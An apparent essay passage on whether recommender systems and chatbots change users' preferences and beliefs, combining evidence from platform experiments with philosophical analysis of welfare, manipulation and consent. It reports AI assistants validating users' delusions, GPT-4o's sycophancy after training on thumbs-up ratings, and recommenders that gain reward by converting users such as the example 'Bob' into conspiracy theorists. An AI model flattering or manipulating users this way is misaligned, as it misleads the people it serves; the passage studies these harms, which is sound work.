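The same experiments provide randomised evidence that exposure changes how people respond later. According to the account that Sigerson and colleagues quote, Bing's users "gradually lost confidence". Google found that people's learned response to mobile advertisements was still growing after many weeks. At the radio service Pandora, the effects of changing the amount of advertising could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. These users had learned something about the service, which counts as a change in cognitive state under the broad definition but is very different from Bob's change. The experiments measured only visits, searches and listening, so they can't show whether anyone's politics or tastes changed.

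Users' responses can also wear off. When Pinterest added notification badges to its app, daily users rose by 7 per cent, but the effect later shrank to 2.5 per cent. A forecast based on the first week would have overestimated how much the badges changed people's habits.

The largest body of evidence on chatbots changing users' beliefs is observational. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over decisions that should express the user's values. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort the user's picture of reality, as when Claude agreed that a user was the target of a government plot. This appeared in 0.076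 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of it. In another 0.018 per cent, users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the assistant had written and later regretting it ("it wasn't me"). They found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement.

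These rates probably undercount harm, because people who regret following advice may not come back and tell the chatbot. They could also overstate what the chatbot caused. Many users arrived with a suspicion and asked the assistant to confirm it, and there was no comparison group of similar people who had talked to a more sceptical assistant or to nobody. Sharma and colleagues also studied each conversation on its own, so they couldn't observe whether reliance builds up over many sessions, as Oberman worries.

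### Chatbots that please at once

In Sharma and colleagues' separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Conversations in which users had already adopted a false belief also scored above average. Those in which users had acted against their values scored well below average, presumably because many of these users already regretted it. A chatbot trained on such ratings would not need to accept a bad rating now to win a good one later, because telling people what they want to hear earns a good rating immediately.

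It is less clear that training favours these replies. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit them, sampled 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models, which score replies during training in place of human judges, to pick the best. Picking more selectively did not change the rate of disempowering answers much, so the preference model did not strongly reward or discourage the behaviour.

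An OpenAI update in April 2025 is better evidence that user approval can shape a deployed chatbot. The update caused GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off", but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

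GPT-4o's sycophancy, if it influenced users at all, brought immediate reward. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI says it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A myopic system would make the same mistake. The episode shows that training selected replies for the approval they earned, as in Williams and colleagues' simulations, but not that it selected them for their effects on users. OpenAI gives no measurements of whether users changed.

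The obvious remedy for this kind of flattery is to reward longer-term satisfaction, which would remove the incentive to please people immediately, whatever the consequences. But it would also supply the long-run objective that an influence action requires. Kuaishou and Pinterest already use such objectives.

### People who push back

Unlike Bob, who never notices what the recommender is doing, real people sometimes notice that a system is influencing them, and the influence can then fade. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* reports an experiment in which a simulated self-driving car tried to make people slow down or give way. The car chose its moves by assuming that a driver would always respond the same way. Forty-five people took part online and ten used a steering wheel and pedals. Each person met the car 36 times on highways, at junctions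 and at roundabouts.

The car's tactics worked at first, but by the end the online group was refusing to yield significantly more often and the in-person drivers were getting significantly further along the road. The in-person drivers had practised until they scored like experts before meeting the car, so better driving is unlikely to explain their result. The online group didn't change significantly at roundabouts, where few had yielded to begin with.

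The influence lasted longer when people couldn't predict it. In another experiment from the same work, 11 people repeatedly crossed paths with a drone. One version of the drone always backed away at the same distance, and people seemed to learn that they could walk on. Another version varied the distance at random and spent much less time backing away than the first over 25 crossings. In the study of 20 drivers, the method that kept its effect was also the one participants rated hardest to predict.

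This is only mildly reassuring about recommenders. The drivers could see the car, knew their score, and lost points whenever they gave way for no reason. Someone reading a feed sees no rival and no score, and may never learn what else the feed could have shown them. The studies also measured people's behaviour, not their preferences. A driver who stops yielding has worked out the car's tactics, whereas Bob would have to recognise that the recommender caused his new enthusiasm.

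Users can also try to steer the algorithm, but they have to give up some enjoyment to do it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a person who decides deliberately whether to start on an item but has less control over when to stop. In its example, someone wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Suppose they listen to ten songs in a row once the singer comes on, but only four calm ones. If they accept the singer with probability f, offering the singer yields 10f songs on average, while offering calm music yields 4. A platform that maximises listening will therefore play the singer unless f is below 0.4, so the user must refuse the singer more than 60% of the time, even though they would have enjoyed the songs.

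This is the reverse of an influence action, because the user gives up reward now to change what the algorithm does later. Shirali proves that it benefits only users who look far enough ahead. Users who don't look that far ahead end up serving the algorithm's objective, even though the model lets users commit to a strategy first. Users may need to look far ahead, but a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that means "not this", can greatly reduce how far. The result assumes that the algorithm works out users' strategies and responds optimally, and that users' interests stay fixed during a session. We can therefore infer little from it about someone like Bob, whose interests may change.

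Strategic users also make click records harder to interpret. Someone who skips a singer to retrain the platform looks the same in the logs as someone who no longer likes that singer, so an analyst could mistake strategic skipping for a change in taste.

### A test that would settle it

To find out whether a policy exists *because* changing users pays, a platform could adapt Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison of training with and without changeable readers. One way to do it would be this:

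1. Fit two models of users to the same records. In one, past recommendations can alter a user's tastes and beliefs. In the other, these stay fixed, though users can still get bored or leave.
2. Train one policy on each model, with the same algorithm, reward and horizon.
3. Assign real users at random to the two policies, and find the points at which the policies recommend different things to people with the same record.
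4. At those points, choose at random which policy's recommendation each person sees, and compare the immediate responses.
5. Later, give both original groups the same feed for several weeks, and count everyone who started, including those who left.

With Bob, the policy trained on changeable users would show a conspiracy theory and the other would leave him alone. If such differences appear in step 3, the possibility of changing users affected what training selected. If the first policy's choices get less reward immediately in step 4 but more over the whole horizon, it gave up reward now for later gain. Step 5 checks whether the people changed, since both groups are seeing the same things by then. Adding a group that keeps the company's existing policy would show which of the two trained policies the existing one resembles.

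The user models are the weak point of the test. If the first model overestimates how easily people change, the policy trained on it may give up reward that it never recovers. The test would then reveal an error in the model rather than a way to increase reward by influencing people. The live results in steps 4 and 5 guard against this.

Parts of the test are already routine. For example, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) randomly assigned people to see reminder videos for a week and tracked their app use, including at night, over the following weeks. Asking about opinions in such a follow-up would show more about changed beliefs than tracking app use can.

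None of the operators' studies described here ran the full comparison, though Pinterest's came closest. On three parts of the site, Wang and colleagues compared rankers that predicted only immediate engagement with rankers that also counted what users did afterwards, and the second kind did slightly better. But their control removed every later reward, including the reward for starting a good session with someone whose tastes never change. A suitable control would remove only the gain from changing the user's preferences.

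An outside researcher would struggle to run such a test. Kuaishou treats a 0.01 per cent change in retention as statistically significant, and detecting effects that small takes millions of users. The companies with that many users also decide whether to publish the results.

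## Does the user's later satisfaction justify the change?

After the first item, influenced Bob gets what he wants every day and rates it highly. If a critic accused the platform of harming him, its managers could cite those ratings as evidence that no one is worse off.

### The case for adding up Bob's scores

The managers' answer is most persuasive if real-time reward measures Bob's welfare at each step. Over ten steps, influence then brings him 800 units of welfare, against 100 if the system leaves him alone. He has one bad day and nine very good ones instead of ten mildly pleasant ones. Natural Bob hates the prospect, but he exists only on the first day. As Carroll and colleagues describe the reasoning, only the current self should judge each moment, because that self is the one living through it. Parents reason similarly when they make a child take piano lessons that the child hates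 but will be glad of as an adult.

Carroll and colleagues recognise that a committed defender could conclude that, if Bob's numbers are right, the system *ought* to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, though they don't accept this conclusion themselves. The defender has to assume that a person's good adds up over time, that scores from a person's different selves are comparable, and that the system has learned the scores accurately.

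Comparability is the easiest assumption to attack. Influenced Bob scores doing nothing at −100 and a conspiracy theory at 100. If we subtract 95 from both, the scores become −195 and 5. He still prefers the conspiracy theory by 200, so his choices would be the same. But influence now earns −100 + 5(H − 1) over H steps, which is less than the 10H from leaving him alone, however long the horizon. We can't tell from influenced Bob's choices which pair of scores is right. Someone would have to set a zero point for each Bob, such as the level at which a day is neither good nor bad for him, and we can't infer that from clicks.

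A determined defender can also accept the influence that turns the user into a generous rater, even though the user's earlier and later selves both oppose it. If higher scores mean higher welfare, the user is better off and both selves are mistaken. Carroll and colleagues reply that when all of a person's selves agree, the system should respect their agreement, since any comparison between the selves is for the person to make. That seems right, but it doesn't help with Bob, whose selves disagree.

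The scores may also be wrong. An algorithm that infers people's goals from their behaviour can treat a weak chess player as if he were trying to lose. Carroll and colleagues point to proofs that learning human biases is impossible in general, so nobody can count on correcting for them. The alternative is to collect unbiased feedback, but people would have to be calm, impartial and fully informed to give it, and Bob is none of these while scrolling through his feed.

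### What if natural Bob objected more strongly?

A defender of real-time reward can argue that the fault lies in the example's numbers. If becoming a conspiracy theorist is really so bad for Bob, natural Bob should score the first item low enough to outweigh all the later rewards, which over ten steps means a score below −800.

Carroll and colleagues answer that natural Bob would then be setting his score in response to what influenced Bob will report, as a strategic voter does, and influenced Bob can do the same. Suppose natural Bob lowers his score to −1,000. Influence now totals −100 over ten steps, less than the 100 from leaving him alone. If influenced Bob raises his score from 100 to 200 an item, the total becomes 800. Natural Bob can then lower his score to −2,000, which brings the total to −200, and the two can keep reversing the result in this way indefinitely.

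A limit on the scores would end the contest, but it would do so by favouring whichever Bob was there first, which doesn't show what is good for Bob. Suppose no score can go beyond 100 in either direction and both Bobs exaggerate as much as they can. Leaving natural Bob alone earns 100H and influencing him earns 100H − 200, so natural Bob wins. But if Bob is already influenced when the system starts, keeping him that way earns 100H and releasing him earns 100H − 200, so influenced Bob wins.

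Even if natural Bob reports honestly, influenced Bob's many later approvals can outweigh his one early objection. At the first step, natural Bob may object to all ten items he foresees, at −100 each, and so report −1,000. Influenced Bob can look ahead just as honestly, but he reports nine times. He counts nine items to come at the second step, eight at the third, and so on, which at 100 each adds up to 4,500. The total with influence is then 3,500, compared with the 550 that natural Bob would report if the system left him alone.

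So natural Bob can't protect himself by stating his preferences more strongly. Someone who believes that there is a fact about how good each step is, and that both Bobs should report it truthfully, can agree with all of this but must still assume that satisfying more desires makes a life go better.

### Parfit's addictive drug

The philosopher Derek Parfit tested that assumption with an imaginary drug in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984). Someone proposes to make your life better by injecting you with it. From then on, you will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful at first, but it becomes very painful if it goes unmet for an hour. You will have a free lifetime supply, so you can always satisfy it at once. The injection isn't pleasant or painful either, and the rest of your day goes on as before. You would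 rather not become an addict, and afterwards you will always regret it, but neither feeling is as strong as the morning craving.

Parfit calls a theory of welfare "Summative" if it adds up all of a person's desires, weighted by strength, counting satisfied ones as positive and unsatisfied ones as negative. Such a theory implies that the injection benefits you, because thousands of intense, satisfied cravings outweigh one mild regret. Parfit finds this implausible, and he seems right.

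Parfit prefers to count only *global* preferences, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Both before and after the injection, you would prefer a life without the addiction. The daily cravings don't count separately, because you have already taken them into account in forming that preference. Ignoring every desire that a person would rather not have would also exclude the cravings, but Parfit shows that this goes too far. Someone in agony has a strong desire for it to stop and would rather not have that desire, so ignoring it would imply that great pain couldn't be bad for anyone.

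Real-time reward adds up reactions as a Summative theory adds up desires, so a higher total doesn't by itself show that Bob is better off. But he isn't necessarily worse off. Unlike Parfit's addict, who wants a cure and gets no pleasure from the drug, influenced Bob wants no cure and may well enjoy what he reads. He also has a global preference, since he wants the system to always show him conspiracy theories.

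When a person's preferences depend on which option they take, Parfit compares how strong those preferences are. He imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, knowing that he would regret neither. If he would be very glad to have stayed in and only mildly glad to have gone out, *Lear* gives him the better evening. With Bob's numbers, this test leads to the uncomfortable conclusion that he has the better life as a conspiracy theorist, because natural Bob prefers a step without conspiracy theories by 110 (10 against −100), while influenced Bob prefers a step with them by 200. Comparing differences removes the arbitrary zero point, but it still assumes that both Bobs score in units of the same size.

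The case for natural Bob is stronger if influenced Bob cares about the truth. Parfit discusses a theory on which a false belief is bad for someone who strongly wants not to be deceived, even if they never find out it is false. If influenced Bob reads conspiracy theories because he wants to know what is really going on, then each false one he rates at 100 frustrates that desire, and his ratings would never show it. Parfit also describes another kind of theory, on which knowledge is good for people and deception is bad for them whether or not they care, so Bob's enthusiasm would be irrelevant.

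Parfit's addict also keeps the rest of his life, but Bob may not. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum post, imagines a pill that would make a happy person abandon their career, goals and loved ones but raise their lifetime satisfaction. The post argues that taking the pill could be worse for someone who would prefer to honour the attachments they have. If Bob loses his friends because of his new interest, adding up his satisfaction treats the friends and the interest as interchangeable, and so leaves out what natural Bob was worried about.

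### Is it a benefit to satisfy a desire you created?

If a neighbour gave you an itch and then scratched it, it would be odd to thank him. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, defends a general principle of this kind, which he calls "antifrustrationism". According to this principle, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference, and having a frustrated one is worse.

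For Bob, we can score each step by how far it falls short of what Bob would most like at that moment. Leaving natural Bob alone has no shortfall at any step. Influencing him has a shortfall of 110 at the first step and none afterwards, and influenced Bob's pleasure in conspiracy theories does not offset the 110. Leaving him alone is therefore better over any horizon. We don't have to compare the two Bobs' scales to conclude this, because a shortfall of zero is zero in any units.

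The principle would also condemn changes that most people welcome. The reader in the earlier example skips long investigative articles for a month and then comes to love them. If she would have been perfectly content without them, the principle implies that she had a dull month and gained nothing. Cliffipedia, an online encyclopedia, reports another objection, that the principle makes an empty world better than one in which people have moderate pleasure and a little suffering. By the same reasoning, someone who never wants anything has a better life than someone who loves a great deal and is occasionally disappointed.

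Cliffipedia also mentions critics who hold that pleasure is good in itself, whether or not it relieves a frustration. Their objection suggests a compromise: satisfying a created desire doesn't benefit a person, but enjoying the satisfaction does. Parfit's drug example neither supports nor undermines this view, because he stipulated that the injections bring no enjoyment. Under the compromise, whether the change benefits Bob depends on how he feels while he reads after being influenced. If he spends every evening furious about a plot, he may be miserable even though he rates each article highly.

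Antifrustrationism has further drawbacks as an objective. If Bob starts out influenced, releasing him causes a shortfall of 200 and keeping him influenced causes none, so the principle favors keeping him influenced as strongly as it favored leaving natural Bob unchanged. A system could also score well on it without giving people anything, by getting them to stop wanting what it doesn't supply.

### Sour grapes

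People also change their own preferences. In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes*, Elster (2016, first published 1983) uses the fox to ask why satisfying people's wants should be the standard of justice when those wants may result from what was available. A utilitarian who consults the fox's preferences will conclude that he loses nothing by being kept from the grapes. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster calls such preferences *adaptive*. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, he meant that they form unconsciously, in response to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

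A feed can have this effect by omission. If it rarely carries local news, readers may stop caring about local news, and the managers can then cite the readers' indifference as a reason to carry even less. Bob's case is different, because the recommender gave him a new want and didn't put anything out of his reach. But the reasoning is circular in the same way, since the managers justify showing him conspiracy theories by citing a preference that he has only because they showed them to him.

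But that alone can't discredit a preference, because it would discredit almost all of them. People love the food they grew up with, and a dancer whose injury ends her career may come to love teaching. Philosophers who defend adaptive preferences argue that many are entirely rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal should determine which ones are good. If the dancer thinks about how she came to prefer teaching and still endorses the preference, others have little standing to call it sour grapes.

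This defence may not be enough to justify the change. Costella, in *A Choice Pump Argument for Adaptive Preferences*, argues that the literature has conflated whether an adaptive preference is rational with whether it contributes to well-being. It may be rational for influenced Bob to read what he now likes, even if he gained nothing by coming to like it.

It is also unclear how much reflection the appraisal should involve. Influenced Bob would immediately endorse his interests if a pop-up asked him, so a quick answer proves little. An answer based on full knowledge of every alternative life would prove much more, but nobody has that knowledge.

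### Being glad afterwards

Writers on *nudges* have made this appraisal more definite. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options, as when a cafeteria lists the healthy dishes first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is acceptable if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, explains that to apply this test, we imagine asking people after the nudge whether it made them better off, supposing they have all the relevant evidence, as much time as they need and no irrational habits of thought. We should also ask whether they are glad they were nudged, and not only whether they are glad of their choice, because some people would rather make their own mistakes.

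This test is stricter than counting clicks, because the influence on Bob passes only if he would still be glad of it after seeing the evidence against the theories.

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, concedes that the criterion is ambiguous and distinguishes several kinds of case. In some, people already have clear preferences and the nudge helps them act on those. In others, they have a self-control problem, which may be the best description of tired Diana's reluctance to exercise. In still others, people would be content with either outcome, or the nudge itself produces the preference by which they later judge it. Bob belongs in this last group, since he'll be glad whether the system influences him or leaves him alone. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the criterion may have no unique answer for life-changing experiences. They think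 a direct comparison of welfare might supply one, despite serious doubts about whether such lives are comparable. For Bob, that approach again raises the problem of comparing his scores.

Even a sincere, well-informed and permanent endorsement can be a poor reason to act. Pettigrew borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus, and a child she conceives now will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months to conceive, there is no risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love her child and won't wish for a different one. She should still wait, even though she can correctly predict that she would be glad she hadn't.

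Perhaps, then, we should put the question both before and after. Natural Bob would say no, so the influence fails. Pettigrew shows that this doesn't work in general either. He gives two versions of a decision about whether to adopt a child, with numbers for how much the person values each life:

| When the person judges | Happy case: child-free | Happy case: parent | Unhappy case: child-free | Unhappy case: parent |
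|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 12 | 8 | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 4 | 128 | 8 | 12 |

In both cases, someone who doesn't adopt keeps the values in the first row. The unhappy parent wants to adopt and is glad of it afterwards, so a nudge towards adoption passes both before and after. Yet they end up with a life they value at 12, when they could have kept one they valued at 120.

### Weighing natural Bob against influenced Bob

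Pettigrew's remedy is to treat a person deciding today as acting on behalf of all their selves, past, present and future. They should therefore judge each possible life by a weighted average of how much the selves *in that life* value it. On this view, a nudge is legitimate if the averages favour it under both the weights the person gives before the nudge and the weights they give after it.

In Pettigrew's illustration, the present self has a weight of ¾ and the future self ¼. The unhappy parent's life scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, less than the 120 for staying child-free, so a nudge to adopt would not be legitimate. The happy parent's life scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, more than the 12 for staying child-free. Because this parent will also favour adoption afterwards, Pettigrew concludes that a government could legitimately nudge them to adopt, even though they currently prefer not to.

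For Bob, let each self's score per step stand for his verdict on a whole life. Natural Bob values a life of conspiracy theories at −100 and influenced Bob values it at 100. If the system leaves him alone, only natural Bob ever exists, and he values that life at 10. When natural Bob gives himself a weight of *w*, the influenced life scores

−100w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 200w,

which is more than 10 only if *w* is below 0.45. With Pettigrew's weights it scores −50, and with equal weights it scores zero, so the influence fails. Influenced Bob will probably give his former self little weight and approve, but the nudge has to pass both times.

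Defending real-time reward amounts to defending one particular choice of weights. If Bob has a separate self for each of the H steps in the horizon and all of them count equally, natural Bob gets a weight of 1/H. The influenced life then scores 100 − 200/H, which is the average real-time reward per step and first exceeds 10 at the third step, as before. Anyone who adds up Bob's scores therefore assumes that natural Bob's opinion should count for less as the horizon grows.

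Pettigrew gives people considerable but not complete freedom to choose their weights. They normally have to give every self some weight, and more to a self whom the decision affects disproportionately, which is a reason to give influenced Bob more weight if he will be around for years. They may give less to a future self in whom they don't recognise themselves, and they need not give any to one whose values they find morally abhorrent. Natural Bob could therefore disregard influenced Bob entirely if the theories promote hatred of some group, but not if they are merely silly.

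If the influenced self's score has any weight above zero, a system can pass the test by making people fanatical enough. With natural Bob's weight at ¾, the influence would pass if influenced Bob valued his life at more than 340 instead of 100. Weighting the scores also depends on comparing them between selves, just as much as simple addition did.

Diana's reward table has the same numbers as Bob's, so her threshold is also 0.45, but the two may weight their selves differently. Diana may easily give her tired self less than 0.45, and if she thinks of the energized Diana as the person she really is, the trainer's nudge passes. Bob wants no conspiracy theories *even if* he later comes to believe them, which suggests that he gives influenced Bob's opinion very little weight. Pettigrew thinks that an outsider can learn people's weights from what they say and how they have chosen in the past. Where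 people haven't settled their weights, he thinks the outsider needs strong evidence of how they would settle them. A recommender that learns only from clicks has no such evidence about Bob when it shows him the first item.

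## Which objections hold whatever state the user starts in?

Natural Bob objects to his first conspiracy theory simply because he doesn't want it. But some people already believe such theories when they join a platform. The system gives up no reward by showing them conspiracy theories, and they don't complain, so if it wrongs them, their reactions won't show it.

### Two recommenders with the same log

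Compare two recommenders that maximise real-time reward. One looks at least three steps ahead at every step, and the other is myopic.

| System | If Bob is natural | If Bob is influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted | Show a conspiracy theory | Show a conspiracy theory |
| Myopic | Do nothing | Show a conspiracy theory |

If Bob starts out influenced, both systems show him a conspiracy theory every day and get a high rating, so their logs are the same. They differ only in what they would do if he changed back. Suppose he spends a month hiking without his phone and loses interest in conspiracy theories. The myopic system would leave his preferences alone, but the far-sighted one would convert him again, against his wishes.

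An objection that rests solely on what Bob wants now applies only while he is natural. It covers the first conversion and would cover a second, but it doesn't count against either system while he stays influenced. Yet even while he is content, it seems to matter that one of the systems wouldn't let him change his mind. Similarly, someone whose friends would hound him for leaving their church is in a worse position than someone whose friends would let him go, even if neither ever thinks of leaving.

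Asking Bob at the start whether he approves doesn't solve the problem, because he might already be influenced. In Carroll and colleagues' example, influenced Bob wants the system to show him conspiracy theories even if he stops believing them, so he would approve his own reconversion in advance. An objection that holds whichever way he starts has to be about how the system changes or maintains his preferences, why it does so, or how much power it has over him.

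### Does the influence get round his reasoning?

Many people would call what happens to Bob manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum give one version of the bypassing account. They define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Bob sees the articles, but he doesn't see that the system chose the first one because converted readers click more. If he starts out influenced, he doesn't see that the feed sustains his interest. The objection therefore holds whichever state he starts in. But the definition is too narrow, because it excludes nagging and guilt trips, which people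 notice and which are standard examples of manipulation.

On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention. If the conspiracy theories are false, a system that keeps supplying them keeps Bob in error, wherever he first picked them up. But someone has to decide what counts as faulty. A recommender that got Bob hooked on accurate chess news would be manipulative only if he was giving chess too much attention, which is hard to judge.

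The pressure account covers nagging and emotional blackmail, in which the manipulator makes it unpleasant to refuse. Bob's recommender does nothing of the kind.

Many of these accounts also assume a manipulator with intentions, which a click predictor lacks. Michael Klenk's account avoids this difficulty by defining manipulation as influencing someone while disregarding whether the method reveals reasons for them to think, feel or act as the influencer wishes. A recommender trained on clicks fits this definition almost by construction, because its reward depends on whether Bob clicks and not on whether the article gives him a good reason to believe anything. We can trace the disregard to the designers, who left such reasons out of the objective, and it is the same whichever state Bob starts in.

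The best reply is that much harmless influence also ignores reasons. Dressing up for a date, for example, tells the other person little about what you are like on an ordinary day. Another reply is that a feed must put something at the top, so it will influence Bob whatever it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this second reply with the example of a man on a packed underground train, on his way to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to shove a rival candidate out of the door. The harmless cases are harder to answer. They suggest that ignoring reasons matters in proportion to what is at stake. If so, a recommender that made Bob fond of sea shanties by the same method would have done him little wrong.

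Sarah Buss goes further and argues that what makes manipulation wrong has little to do with autonomy. She says that the victim still makes the choice, and that an autonomous person wouldn't reject all manipulation, since courtship is full of it. One reply is that false beliefs make people less able to achieve their chosen ends. Her point about what people would reject has little force for natural Bob, who explicitly rejects this influence, but it has more for influenced Bob, who doesn't.

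### Who produced his consent?

Medical ethicists widely hold that a patient's consent is invalid if the doctor obtained it by manipulation. Similarly, a platform that cites Bob's ratings after influencing him relies on approval that its own system produced. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that once an AI system can alter people's preferences, their engagement and purchases are not independent evidence that they are better off. It also argues that the more powerful the system's influence, the more we should demand other safeguards and evidence, including disclosure, a way to contest or reverse the change, and separate measures of well-being.

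A user's approval of a change is much weaker evidence that the change was good if the system selected it for approval. Suppose half the changes a platform makes to its users are good for them. If people approve of 95 per cent of the good changes and 20 per cent of the bad ones, someone's approval raises the probability that the change was good from 50 to 83 per cent. But a system that selects for approval will favour bad changes that people like. If this increases the share of bad changes people approve of from 20 to 90 per cent, approval raises the probability only to about 51 per cent.

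This objection applies less fully when the user starts in the influenced state. If a friend converted Bob before he joined, the system didn't produce his approval on the first day. It did from the second day on, because in this example he returns to his natural state as soon as the system leaves him alone. The objection doesn't apply to someone who would have remained a conspiracy theorist anyway, since the system didn't cause his approval.

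One reply is that teachers and parents also produce the approval they receive. A violin teacher whose reluctant pupil comes to love the instrument has created the gratitude she later enjoys, and nobody thinks she has cheated. But the pupil's gratitude isn't the only evidence that the teaching was good. The pupil can quit, the parents can watch a lesson, and anyone can hear whether the playing has improved. A platform that offers only Bob's ratings has no comparable evidence.

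### Changed for the sake of a score

Some philosophers object to manipulation because it treats a person as a device to operate. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is "interested in reasons not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Massimo Renzo adds that the victim can still decide, but the manipulator uses that ability for his own ends. Bob does his own reading, arguing and clicking, and all of it raises the platform's score. This is true whether the system changed Bob's preferences or only keeps them as they were.

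But most people who change us are also paid for it. A physiotherapist earns a living by getting patients to do exercises they dislike. Payment alone can't be the objection, so we should ask what the influencer would do if the payment and the person's good conflicted. A decent physiotherapist would stop recommending an exercise that turned out to injure people, even if it sold more appointments. The recommender, by contrast, would turn Bob into whichever kind of user clicks most, whether that was a conspiracy theorist or a gardener.

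Bob would be luckier as a gardener, but the system would have treated him the same way. Some readers will think this shows the objection is too strict, since Bob the gardener has nothing to complain about. Renzo is willing to be this strict and argues that even someone who manipulates you into reaching your *own* goal imposes an end on you, namely reaching that goal.

### Power over him

In republican political theory, freedom means not being subject to another's unchecked power. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies this idea to advertising and social media algorithms, using the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination. On that account, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in some of the other's choices at will and with impunity. In the standard example, a slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere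 at any moment. Pettit says freedom requires open doors and also "no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less with impunity.

This objection fits the comparison of the two recommenders better than the others do because it concerns what a system *could* do to Bob, so it applies on days when he is content as much as on the day his preferences change. Hamilton points out that such power can alter behaviour even when no one uses it. For example, someone secretly shopping for an engagement ring browses in private mode in case targeted advertisements reveal the surprise.

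Oberman turns Pettit's idea into a quantity. A person's power is the value they can guarantee by their own choices, whatever the adviser says, including things it would never say. Suppose the right action is worth 1 in every round and the wrong action is worth 0, with a discount factor of 0.9. Someone who acts alone can guarantee a discounted total of 10. If they follow the adviser a fifth of the time, they can guarantee only 8, even if its advice has always been right. The measure holds the person's goals fixed, so it captures a driver's dependence on a navigation app but not Bob's conversion.

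One reply is that an algorithm has no will, so it can't dominate anyone. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that rule by algorithm could even reduce domination, since it removes the discretion of moody or biased officials. But they add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, its customers must be able to challenge the decisions. Hamilton accepts this and argues that social media companies don't meet such a condition. He thinks the algorithm gives power to the people who run it.

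A better reply is that Bob can delete the app, which does constrain the platform while he is natural. Once he is influenced, he no longer wants to leave, so the constraint weakens when he needs it. The threat of one user leaving also does little to limit a platform's power over a population. If an item converts one reader in a thousand, each reader runs little risk, but a platform that shows it to 50 million people converts 50,000 of them.

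The objection applies equally to a platform that could convert Bob but never does, so it proves less than it might seem to. It is an objection to the company's position of power over Bob, which a gentler policy wouldn't change. The remedy is some way of holding the company to account, which doesn't help an engineer decide which article to show.

### The personal trainer

The AI trainer nudges Diana to exercise when she is tired and doesn't want to, and she approves once she is energized. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, but many people would find the trainer more acceptable than the recommender.

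The four objections don't simply confirm that judgement, because they can also apply to Diana's trainer. The trainer produced energized Diana's approval, just as the recommender produced influenced Bob's. If the company earns money from each workout, the trainer changes her for the sake of a score. It also has the same kind of power over her as the recommender has over Bob. On the pressure account, the trainer is worse than the recommender, because it nags Diana by buzzing her phone until she gets up, and the recommender never nags Bob.

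The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. The tactic seems right on balance, but it would still have been better to find another way. The same could be true of the trainer. If a plain reminder would get Diana off the couch, a guilt trip is harder to defend, even if she is glad of it afterwards.

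A rule that uses only rewards and transitions must treat Diana and Bob the same way. If it is right to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, the rule will get one of them wrong. Carroll and colleagues therefore conclude that reward structure can't identify the right behaviour.

For any particular pair, a designer could get round this by adding a label to the state that records which app is running, and then scoring the two apps differently. But the designer would then be supplying an answer that the rewards didn't contain. Hand-labelling also wouldn't work for a social media feed, which may push people towards or away from too many hobbies, holiday destinations and political parties to label.

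The argument requires only that the right answers for Bob and Diana could differ, not that nudging Diana is right. Carroll and colleagues rate converting Bob as undesirable, leaving Diana alone as more or less desirable, and nudging her as hard to assess. They worry that the nudge is paternalistic, since a tired person may be entitled to some peace.

### Facts that the rewards leave out

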